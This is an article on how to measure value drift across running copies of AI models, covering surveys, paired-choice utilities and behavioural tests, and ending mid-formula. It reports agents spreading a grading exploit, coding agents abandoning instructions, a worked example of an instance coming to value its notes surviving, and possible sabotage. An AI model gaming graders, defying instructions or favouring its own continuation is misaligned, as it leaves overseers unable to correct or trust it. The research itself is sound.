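# Measuring value drift in populations of AI model instances and in single instances

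## Instances, populations and what counts as value drift

In AI research, value drift is a lasting change in the aims or priorities that guide a system's choices. The question arises mainly for large language models, programs that generate text and that companies increasingly run as agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. One model can run as thousands of copies at once. The copies start out alike, but each encounters different users and problems, and some keep notes from one day to the next. Their priorities may diverge or all shift in the same direction. To measure drift, a researcher has to define what counts as one copy, score its priorities, and distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation, since a model rarely gives the same answer twice.

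### Weights, context, memory and instances

A language model's weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Its context is the text it is working on at a given moment, such as instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the output of tools. The text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token the model computes vectors that it stores and uses when it processes later ones. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) counts 64,000 separate streams of information from the first hundred tokens to the prediction at the 101st in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards. The weights and the text determine all of these vectors, so anyone who has both can rebuild the state of a conversation almost exactly, which no psychologist can do with a person.

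Memory is information that outlasts the context. Redwood Research, in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, distinguishes working memory, which serves a single task, from long-term memory, which an AI system writes and later reads across many tasks and perhaps throughout its deployment. Long-term memory may be a file of notes, a searchable database, or simply a codebase that many copies edit. *Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), distinguishes episodic agents, which reset after each task, from agents whose behaviour depends on state they accumulated earlier. An agent of the second kind need not run continuously. One that runs once a day and reads yesterday's notes qualifies, and its behaviour can change over time even though its weights stay the same.

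An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and, where it has one, its own memory. It is distinct from the machine it runs on. Successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, an example Beckmann and Butlin take from the philosopher David Chalmers, and a single chip may process many conversations in parallel. Beckmann and Butlin use "virtual instance" for the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware, and defend it as one of three leading candidates for something like an individual mind. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people recognise an AI character, reports six ways to divide up the same system: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the model together with the software around it.

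Researchers can measure drift in instances without deciding whether any instance is a mind, but they do have to decide when an instance ends. If a developer replaces the weights but keeps the memory, Beckmann and Butlin would count a new virtual instance, whereas Chalmers's preferred unit, the "thread", would continue. The thread is often more useful for measurement because the record continues through the change of weights, which researchers can then treat as a cause of drift. A population is all the instances under study, whether or not they share weights.

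### How instances of one model come to differ

Chance is the most immediate source of difference. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable but often doesn't. The AI company Thinking Machines traced this to server load in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the computer adds first and 0.1 if it subtracts first. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the batch size affects the order of addition. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding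 error can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there.

A different context has a larger and more systematic effect, and memory makes the effect last. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the same model with no memory, with neutral memories and with biased ones, using five trials for each scenario. Biased memories led every model to choose worse settings when it called a tool, while neutral memories had little effect. On questions without a checkable answer, *DRIFTLENS* (2026) finds that stored cues about a user shift the reasoning that models write out by about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, well above the shift in controls that add only noise. Memory can also make chance differences last, because an instance that happens to give one answer and saves it will read that answer again in later sessions.

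Finally, developers can change the weights. Redwood Research considers a company that retrains its model every few days on recent conversations and code, so that what some instances did shapes all later instances. Instances also affect one another directly. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems and shared a library of successful submissions. One agent discovered an exploit in the grading system, which spread through the library and later through messages. A group of agents was reluctant at first but adopted the exploit under competitive pressure, while others reported it. The population's conduct changed within a single run, but it is less clear whether any agent's priorities did, because an agent that had always put winning first could have copied the exploit as soon as it saw it.

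### Why anyone wants to measure it

Companies usually test a model's motives before they release it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a risk report should not assume that motives at launch stay representative throughout a deployment. While developers can still retrain the model or wipe its memory, they can repair drift once they notice it. Drift matters more in forecasts about a large collective of AI systems that people could no longer correct, because the outcome would depend on the aims the collective had when correction stopped and on how those aims changed afterwards. Nobody can check a claim that those aims would stay fixed, even on today's systems, without a way to track aims over time.

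Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined a pessimistic view of drift, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an AI system that starts out aligned, pursuing the aims its developers intended, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed and imperfect tests. They simulated 10,000 agents, each with its own probability of drifting and its own chance of escaping detection. Alignment fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest. When they started with fewer slow drifters, much more misalignment built up before the rate levelled off. The forecast therefore depended on how drift rates varied between agents, which an average would not show. In a small experiment, they found little drift in a Llama model, while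 misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell. They guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless.

### A score, and four ways it can change

Let y(i,t,k) be the score of instance i at wave t on repetition k. A wave is one round of measurement in a study that repeats the same test over time. The score may come from a questionnaire, from choices in a task or from the model's internal activity. A repetition tests the same instance in the same state, so that state must be restored before each trial. Otherwise, the instance's first answer would carry over into the second trial. Write m(i,t) for the average of y(i,t,k) over very many repetitions. This is the instance's true score at that wave in the statistical sense, meaning the level around which its scores scatter, whether or not that level reflects anything deeper about the instance.

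Four kinds of change follow from it.

- Mean shift is the change in the population's average, M(2) − M(1), where M(t) is the average of m(i,t) over all instances.
- Change in spread is the change in the variance of m(i,t) across instances from one wave to the next.
- Rank-order stability concerns positions relative to others. It is the correlation, across instances, between their ranks on one value at wave 1 and at wave 2.
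- Ipsative stability concerns one instance at a time and needs scores on several values. It is the correlation, across those values, between the instance's own ordering at wave 1 and at wave 2.

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) illustrate the last two by asking whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and whether Jack always values tradition more than he values benevolence.

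A population can pass one of these tests and fail another. The table gives hypothetical true scores, from 0 to 10, for four instances on two values.

| Instance | Candour, wave 1 | Candour, wave 2 | Caution, wave 1 | Caution, wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The mean and spread of the candour scores stay the same, but the order of the instances reverses, giving a rank correlation of −1. Every instance's caution score rises by two points, so the mean shifts and the rank correlation is +1. All four instances still put candour above caution, so the ipsative ordering is unchanged. If caution had risen by five points instead of two, the rank correlation would still be +1, but every instance would now put caution first. Spread can also change on its own. If A and B each gained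 two points of candour from their wave 1 scores while C and D each lost two, the mean and the ranks would not change, but the variance would rise from 1.25 to 9.25 and the population would split into two groups.

In people, average traits can stay stable while individuals change. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* (Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung, 2022) followed American college students, initially 259 of them, through four waves over a year and a half. Their average personality scores hardly changed, but their ranks and individual profiles changed a good deal more. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) tracked the values of 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and found an average ipsative correlation of 0.61 and an average rank-order correlation of 0.44. Because people are generally thought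 to have values, figures like these give a rough benchmark for what counts as "stable".

Kovač and colleagues applied both correlations to language models, but compared conversation topics instead of points in time. Each model discussed grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, then answered a standard 40-item values questionnaire. In the most stable of the 21 models, the model's own ordering of values had a correlation of 0.84 across topics. When that model played sixty Tolkien characters, the characters' positions relative to one another had a correlation of only 0.43. These results show how much scores can change when only the topic changes. They do not measure drift, because such changes can occur without any lasting change in the model.

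### Splitting the spread

Suppose that a researcher tests many instances at one wave and finds that the scores vary. The law of total variance says how much of this can come from where. In words, the total variance equals the average variance of repeated scores around each instance's own mean, plus the variance of those means across instances. In symbols, at wave t:

Var[y(i,t,k)] = Eᵢ[Varₖ(y(i,t,k))] + Varᵢ[m(i,t)]

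Eᵢ is the average over instances, Varₖ is the variance over repetitions, and Varᵢ is the variance over instances. The first term on the right is within-instance variance and the second is between-instance variance. The law holds for any score distribution with finite variance.

In the table, the true candour scores at wave 1 have a variance of 1.25. If each instance's answers vary around its true score with a variance of 3.75, the total variance is 5, and three quarters of it comes from variation within instances. A researcher who asked each instance only once per wave could easily report that ranks had changed when none had. Asking each instance several times per wave allows the researcher to estimate the two parts separately. New instances with the same weights, the same prompt and empty memories have the same true score, so their between-instance variance is zero, and testing a thousand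 of them is equivalent to testing one instance a thousand times.

### Other things called drift

Several researchers use "drift" for changes that can occur while aims stay the same. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, calls the variability of answers to a repeated prompt "baseline behavioural drift". The number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for a small Llama model at temperature 0, and about 0.99 for both at temperature 0.7. This measure counts every rewording as a new answer. It also varies k and holds t fixed, so in the notation above it belongs to within-instance variance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes better between consistency, which is getting the same result under identical conditions, and agent drift, which is a progressive departure from original behaviour or intent.

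"Drift" is also commonly used to mean loss of performance. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an index of twelve components, including tool choice, agreement between agents, length of output and how often a human has to step in. It projects that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that drift, but these figures come from simulated workflows, so they are not evidence of how often real agents decline. A drop in performance also would not by itself show value drift, because an agent can get worse at its work while keeping the same priorities. An agent whose priorities have changed may still perform very well. In one of Rath's examples, a financial agent's reports gradually shift from stressing risks to stressing opportunities. The agent may now weigh risk differently, which could be value drift, or it may only have started using more optimistic language.

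Changes of topic and style are the easiest to confuse with changes of value, because they appear in the same sentences. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took snapshots of a long real coding session and questioned copies of the model at each point, leaving the original session undisturbed. A model that disclaims any preference in a fresh chat might, after hours of debugging, name Python as its favourite language. Of 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.3 points on a three-point scale of how much they sounded like the usual assistant. The researchers call this persona drift, by which they mean a change in how the model responds, and they do not assume that anything underneath has changed. Their results support that caution, since shuffled or unrelated sessions had a comparable effect and one short exchange restored the usual manner in nearly every model they tried it on.

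It is harder to decide whether departure from an instruction counts as value drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents readily abandoned constraints that went against security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. An agent that disobeys increasingly, but only in one direction, may have steady values that the instruction never displaced. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated discussions among agents with assigned cultural values. Many failed to adopt the assigned profile at the outset, and comparatively little changed afterwards. The baseline for value drift is therefore what an instance's choices favoured at the first wave, regardless of what it was told to favour.

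### Four positions on what to measure

Some researchers would give instances the same questions about their values at every wave of measurement. Others would compare the choices that instances make when two aims conflict. A third approach tracks how their activations, the internal vectors a model computes while producing its output, move along directions associated with particular traits. All three approaches need measurement invariance, the condition that a given score means the same thing at every wave. Sceptics deny that a single instance has settled values at all, so they would attribute a change in its score only to a change in what prompted the answer.

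## Asking many instances the same questions repeatedly

The simplest way to look for value drift is to ask instances about their values, wait, and ask again. This is cheap. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models answer a 68-item questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people, and reported a total cost of 90 to 160 dollars, or at most about four cents per questionnaire. At that price, a thousand instances could each answer ten times for around 400 dollars. Instances with long memories would cost more, because the model has to process the memory before it answers. Surveys can also run for months. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) collected answers to more than 12,000 questions from 12 models over more than 100 days.

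Researchers can survey a model without access to its weights or activations, so outsiders can survey commercial models. A survey also scores several named values at once, so a researcher can report, for example, that caution rose while candour stayed the same. Researchers can calculate all four kinds of change described above from one set of answers.

### The instruments

Most value surveys of language models use questionnaires written for people. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten basic values, including benevolence, security, tradition, achievement and power. His Portrait Values Questionnaire is the 40-item test that Kovač and colleagues gave to models. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who wants to be rich, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person on a six-point scale. The score for a value is the average rating of its items.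 Researchers usually subtract the respondent's average over all 40 items from each score, because some respondents give high ratings to everything. In a study of drift, this correction can hide a change. If an instance rated every item one point higher in the second wave, its corrected scores would stay the same, so the raw scores are worth keeping too.

Social scientists have run the World Values Survey, which covers social and political attitudes, in more than 100 countries since 1981. It includes questions on whether most people can be trusted, whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth, and how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. The organisers publish the answers by country, so a researcher can see whether a population of instances is moving towards any country's average answers. Some items, such as those on religious attendance, make little sense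 for a computer program.

A forced-choice question presents two outcomes and requires the model to pick one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. An instance can score honesty and kindness equally high on a rating scale, but a forced choice shows which one it would give up, which comes closer to the definition of values as priorities that guide choices.

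### Running one wave

Suppose a company wants to run a monthly survey of several thousand agents with long-term memories. The researcher draws a random sample of agents from each kind of work, saves each sampled agent's context and memory, and questions copies of that saved state so that the original never stores the answers. The researcher also needs fresh-instance controls, which are new instances of the same weights with empty memories that take the same test in the same survey wave. If the controls shift as much as the working agents, the cause is probably the weights, the surrounding software or the test, rather than the agents' experiences.

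The order of the items can affect the answers. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days, always in a new chat. Two runs on the same day used the same order and differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per item, depending on the chatbot. Runs on consecutive days used different orders and differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order, since one more day of news could hardly change a judgment of something a president did years ago. If all instances received one order at the first wave and another at the second, the effect of the order could look like a mean shift. To avoid this, a researcher who plans ten repetitions can draw ten random orders once and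 use the same ten for every instance at every wave. In forced choices, each outcome should also appear equally often as option A and as option B.

A researcher can send the questionnaire in one message or item by item. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, sent each of 157 items as a separate request so that no answer could influence the next. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent all 68 items together. When they split the same questionnaire into 12 messages, one model's scores moved by as much as 1.26 standard deviations. Either format is defensible, but the format and the wording have to stay the same from wave to wave. Shao and colleagues tried one wording in April 2026 and another in June, and acknowledge that the differences may partly reflect changes in the models over those two months.

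Researchers need to decide in advance how to count refusals. Shao and colleagues tried each item up to five times and recorded it as missing if no attempt produced a valid answer. This left 13.3% of items unanswered, ranging from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They averaged only the answered items, rather than counting missing ones as zero, and analysed the rate of missing answers as a separate result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which uses forced choices, instead counts an unusable reply as half a vote for each option. This keeps every trial in the data but makes a refusal look like indifference. For example, copies of one instance might choose honesty over loyalty in 90 of 100 trials at wave 1, then refuse 40 times at wave 2 and split the other 60 trials in the same proportion, 54 to 6. With half votes, the wave 2 result is 74 to 26,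 which looks like a weaker preference even though only the refusal rate has changed.

### Turning paired choices into utilities

A list of forced choices does not yet give a score for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues obtained scores with a random-utility model, a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It assumes that the utility of an outcome, meaning how much the respondent values it, varies a little from one comparison to the next. The variation follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

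P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(0) is 0.5, so two outcomes with equal means each win half the time, and Φ(1) is about 0.84. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that make the observed choices most probable.

For example, an instance might compare three outcomes: a user finishes a project on time, a charity receives 100 dollars, and the instance's own notes survive a software update. For simplicity, every σ is 1, so the denominator is √2. If copies of the instance choose the project over the charity in 76 of 100 trials, the gap between the two means is √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.76), or about 1.0. If they choose the charity over the notes in 64 of 100 trials, that gap is about 0.5. With the charity at 0, the project is at 1.0 and the notes are at −0.5. The copies should then choose the project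 over the notes, a pair not yet tested, in about 86 of 100 trials, because Φ(1.5/√2) is about 0.86. If they do, one set of utilities describes all three results. If they usually choose the notes, the preferences are circular and no set of utilities fits them.

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 23 models and 500 outcomes. More capable models had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Circular preferences among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas coin-toss answers would produce them 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their paper appeared in early 2025, so even its newest models are now around two years old, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) replicates the link between capability and coherence on a wider range of models with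 new sets of outcomes.

Because the samples were independent, these results show that fresh instances of the model, given a particular prompt, choose as if they shared one ranking. This is good evidence that the ranking is not an accident of sampling. The results do not show that one instance would keep the same ranking after a month of work, or that the ranking would stay the same in a different context, which sceptics dispute.

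### Comparing utilities across instances and waves

To measure drift, a researcher would fit a separate set of utilities for each instance at each wave and compare them. The fitted values can't be compared directly, because adding 10 to every μ, or doubling every μ and every σ, leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Each fit therefore needs a fixed zero and a fixed unit. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which fits utilities separately for different deployment contexts, includes "no change" among its 50 outcomes and sets that outcome's utility to zero in every fit. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes the unit by setting σ to 1 for every outcome.

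Suppose the charity's utility in the example above is fixed at zero, and at wave 2 the instance chooses the charity over the notes in only 36 of 100 trials but still chooses the project over the charity in 76. The utility of the notes has risen from −0.5 to +0.5, while the project's is still 1.0. The instance now prefers the survival of its notes to a donation to charity, a change that could matter to its developers.

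Both conventions can mislead. If the instance had come to care less about the charity, both the project and the notes would appear to have risen. With σ fixed at 1, an instance whose answers became more random would appear to have weaker preferences about everything, since all its choices would move towards 50 to 50. Reporting the rank correlation between the two sets of utilities along with the individual changes therefore helps, because neither convention affects the correlation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* includes a useful check on the quality of each fit, which tests whether saving more members of the same group, such as one animal species, receives a higher utility than saving fewer.

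The choice of pairs can also create false differences. Mazeika and colleagues chose each new pair to be the most informative comparison, so two instances tested this way would answer partly different questions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* addresses this problem when comparing models. It draws a random set of item pairs with replacement, refits every model's utilities on that same set, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The spread of the differences shows how much they depend on the particular items. The same procedure would work for two waves of one instance. To draw a conclusion about a whole population, the researcher would also have to resample the instances, because the survey includes only a sample of them.

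The main obstacle is the number of questions. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, for a total of 102,960 requests. With adaptive selection, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* needed 12,500 comparisons for 500 items, about a tenth of all possible pairs. Doing the same for a thousand instances would still take 12.5 million comparisons per wave. Fifty outcomes have only 1,225 pairs, so a survey of a large population would probably have to focus on the few dozen outcomes that matter most.

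### How repeatable the answers are

A survey can detect drift only if an instance that has not changed gives similar answers each time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this with models released up to mid-2026. They gave each model the profiles of 30 real Lithuanian employees, including age, education, job and employer size, and told it to answer a workplace questionnaire as each person. They repeated this 20 times per model with new random seeds. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from real differences between those tested, ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across models, with a median of 0.87. Of the 31 models with repeated runs, 23 scored at least 0.78, a published figure for people.

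These figures are high, but they depend heavily on the panel, because the researchers wrote large differences between respondents into the prompts. They measured the effect of such differences in another experiment by changing a single field of a profile and running the questionnaire again. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, switching education level by 0.33, and switching gender by only 0.06.

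A panel of near-identical copies would give a much lower ICC even if each copy answered just as consistently. An ICC of 0.87 means that the variance between respondents is about 6.7 times the variance within them. Suppose the same model ran as 30 agents with similar memories, whose true scores were spread a tenth as widely as those of the 30 simulated employees. Variance scales with the square of the spread, so the variance between agents would be a hundred times smaller, or 0.067 times the variance within them. The ICC would be 0.067/1.067, or about 0.06. For fresh instances with identical prompts, it would be zero. The median of 0.87 therefore shows that random variation is small compared with the difference between, say, a young clerk and an experienced manager, but a questionnaire might still miss the subtler differences that build up between agents doing similar jobs.

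Shao and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. They also report high ICCs for most models, but their ICCs compare questionnaire items. A model's ICC is high when it reliably agrees with some statements and disagrees with others, for instance when it always endorses fairness and always rejects cruelty. A high ICC is therefore evidence that a model's profile of answers is repeatable, which is a precondition for measuring ipsative stability, but it doesn't show whether two instances of the model differ.

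Another of their tests gives a better measure of how much information the answers contain. They trained classifiers on four of the five runs and used them to identify which model had produced the answers in the remaining run. The classifiers were right 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The pattern of missing answers alone was enough to identify the model in 67% to 78% of cases. Accuracy across languages was lower, at 78% at best. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's data, switching from Lithuanian to English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two runs in the same language. If the agents in a population work in several languages, the researcher should survey them all in one language, or at least survey each agent in the same language at every wave.

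### Interviews

Questionnaires cover only the values their designers thought of. Interviews are more open-ended, and AI companies have begun to automate them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports interviews of the model by Claude Opus 4.6, about 50 on each of 17 aspects of the model's situation, such as its lack of long-term memory, its lack of say in its own training, and abusive users. The interviewer varied its style and follow-up questions. At the end of each interview, Mythos Preview stated its overall view, suggested an improvement, and rated its feelings and its uncertainty on seven-point scales. It rated its feelings as mildly negative in 43.2% of answers, neutral in 20.9% and mildly positive in 33.8%.

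A language model then rated how consistent the final statements on each topic were. The average rating was above 8, where 8 meant "highly consistent", and newer models scored higher than older ones. Views on a conversation ending varied more than most, and the interviewed model was sometimes neutral and sometimes negative about having no say in its deployment. Leading questions also swayed it somewhat, though it usually kept its core position.

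Consistent answers could come from a settled attitude or from a formula learned in training. Anthropic raises the second possibility and offers some evidence against its simplest form, in which the model repeats stock phrases. When asked a varied set of questions about its circumstances, the older Claude Opus 4.6 opened 54% of its responses with the same phrase, whereas at most 8% of Mythos Preview's responses shared any five-word sequence. However, a model can learn to express one trained opinion in many ways. In 83% of the interviews, Mythos Preview raised the concern that training had made its self-reports unreliable.

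Interviews like these could serve as waves in a study of drift if the interviewer and judge models stayed the same. Otherwise, a change in the scores might come from an upgrade to either model. The judge's consistency score cannot replace an ICC, because it does not separate random variation from the effects of different interviewers.

### Political surveys across versions and days

Political attitudes have the longest record of repeated measurement in language models. *Turning right?* (2025), a study by Chinese researchers, gave several ChatGPT models the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on an economic and a social axis. According to Euronews (2025), the researchers asked each model the questions more than 3,000 times. They found a statistically significant shift to the right in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the models remained in the libertarian-left quarter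 of the compass.

With thousands of repetitions, even a small difference becomes statistically significant, so the size of a shift matters more than its significance. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) reports scores on axes from −10 to +10. GPT-3.5 scored −6.59 on economic questions and −6.07 on social questions, while GPT-4 scored −5.40 and −4.73. The paper calls these differences, about 6% and 7% of the axis, negligible. Both models are now old, and comparisons between versions measure what developers changed, not drift in a running instance.

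Aksoy, Weber and colleagues object in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that most research still tests a single version once, although companies update their models often and without notice. Testing more often helps show when a change happened. Nogueira and colleagues (*Changing Tunes*, 2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. They report a small shift to the right that often coincided with the release of a new version, and more hedging over time.

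By running the questions twice a day, Vasilyev found changes that weekly waves could easily have missed. Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on 15 September 2026 and four other days that week. It normally scored 2.5% or less of presidential actions as zero, but on those days the share averaged 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released a successor, and Vasilyev could not establish the cause. A study with two waves might have sampled one of those days and reported a shift in the model's judgments that disappeared within a week.

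On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service, and its chatbot's answers changed for the rest of the month. The average absolute score fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and the average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Vasilyev also plotted the average difference between two days' answers against the number of days between them, and Mistral's line rose steadily from 0.67 to about 1.0. Most of that rise came from this single change rather than gradual drift, because the further apart two days are, the more likely the change is to fall between them.

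Each of these runs took place in a new chat, so an instance's earlier experiences could not explain the changes. Researchers surveying long-running agents could easily have mistaken such changes for effects of experience, but fresh-instance controls would have revealed the mistake. Apart from such changes in the service, the answers were fairly stable. For the other four configurations, the average difference between runs 25 days apart was only 0.06 to 0.14 points larger than between runs one day apart.

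### Surveying agents after different kinds of work

Researchers can test whether experience changes an agent's answers by assigning the experience at random. Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, did this in 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent was "Worker C" in a team of four and summarised a technical document. Half the agents had their work accepted quickly with clear feedback, while the rest went through five or six rounds of revision in which the manager rejected adequate work without explaining why. The researchers also varied pay, which was either equal or based on performance, a coin toss or a preference for another kind of worker. Some managers were respectful and others curt, and half the agents were told that low performers might be shut down and replaced. Afterwards each agent rated political statements on a scale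 from 1 to 7.

Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The largest effect was in Sonnet 4.5, with a Cohen's d of −0.6, meaning the two groups' averages differed by 0.6 standard deviations. The raw differences were small. Imas, a co-author, puts them at 2% to 5% of the scale in a post of the same title. That is roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A shift this small can produce a fairly large d because the agents' answers varied so little.

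Unequal pay and a curt manager made no big difference to attitudes in any of the models. In Sonnet 4.5, but not in the other models, repetitive work increased support for redistribution and labour unions, criticism of inequality, and the belief that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. Agents in the repetitive condition also had longer sessions and read more rejections, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of repetition, session length and rejections.

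These answers came at the end of the session, with the rejections still in the agent's context, so the effect could have been temporary. Imas suggests that the agents may have been playing the role of an overworked employee. A smaller follow-up of 320 sessions tested whether the effect could persist. Agents wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance, and new agents read these notes before doing the easy version of the work. Notes from the repetitive condition rarely mentioned politics and mostly described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told its reader to remember "the feeling of having no voice". The new agents that received these notes still expressed more radical attitudes on average.

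The follow-up result is closer to value drift than the main result, because the change outlasted the context that produced it. The researchers call the follow-up preliminary, and it covers only one handover, so it doesn't show whether the effect would fade or build up over many. Some of the agents' writing also showed that they were aware of being in an experiment, which may have influenced their answers. The survey did not establish that the agents worked any differently. Agents that doubt the system might shirk or even sabotage their tasks, and the team planned to test this in later experiments.

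## Comparing what instances do

Behavioural tests, which examine an agent's work, could show whether Hall and Nguyen's overworked agents also worked differently. An instance's aims matter to other people mainly through its choices, such as whether it reports a fault, how it spends money, and what it does when an instruction conflicts with something it seems to care about.

A choice that requires giving something up is also harder to imitate than a stated attitude. Language models learn from many texts in which people describe their values, so a model can write a convincing statement about honesty without any tendency to act on it. To imitate honesty in its choices, the model would have to keep giving up other things it pursues, such as finishing the task or pleasing the user, even when nobody mentions honesty. A model that did this reliably would prioritise honesty for most practical purposes.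 The argument is weaker when the model gives something up only in a simulation, or when it recognises that it is being tested.

Stated views and choices can change by different amounts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on an issue before and after having them debate or read about it. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. After debates, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. After reading long texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its stated position in 13.0% of cases and its behaviour in 25.6%, so measuring only stated positions would have missed much of the change. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

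### Setting up a test

A behavioural test needs a fixed scenario in which two aims conflict. For example, a manager might ask an agent that writes weekly product reports to leave out a minor defect so that a launch can go ahead. The agent can comply, refuse or negotiate, for instance by proposing a footnote. As in a survey, the researcher runs many copies from a saved state. The researcher codes each run as one of the three choices, then repeats the scenario unchanged at the next wave. Behavioural divergence is the statistical distance between the two sets of choices. Several scenarios with the same conflict make a better test than one, because choices in a single scenario can change for reasons specific to it.

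*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* is a good model for the procedure. Each agent worked through 12 programming tasks under an instruction that favoured one value over another. In one codebase, every task required the agent to switch a setting called "anonymize" on or off, so a simple text search could record the choice. The researchers shuffled the tasks for each run so that a difficult task at the end would not look like drift. For each pair of values, they ran four versions ten times each, varying which value the instruction favoured and whether the code contained comments arguing against the instruction. The versions without such comments were the baseline. When the instruction favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task.

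Coding the choices involves some judgment. The researchers left out tasks that an agent refused, because a refusal did not show which setting it would have chosen. In the product-report scenario, however, refusal is one of the outcomes of interest. The text search also found some violations in the baseline runs that a second model did not flag. The second model looked only for deliberate violations, and the researchers suspect that these agents had failed to follow the instruction by mistake, so a coded choice may not reflect what an instance intended.

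### Measuring the distance between two sets of choices

Suppose that at wave 1 the agent complies in 70% of runs, negotiates in 20% and refuses in 10%. At wave 2 the shares are 60%, 22% and 18%. The simplest measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of choice x at the two waves. Here the distance is ½(0.10 + 0.02 + 0.08) = 0.10. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two waves have no choice in common. A distance of 0.10 means at least 10 of every 100 runs would have to end differently to turn one set of shares into the other. The distance does not show which choices became more or less common, so a researcher should report the shares as well.

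The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with their average, M, which here is 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σₓ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

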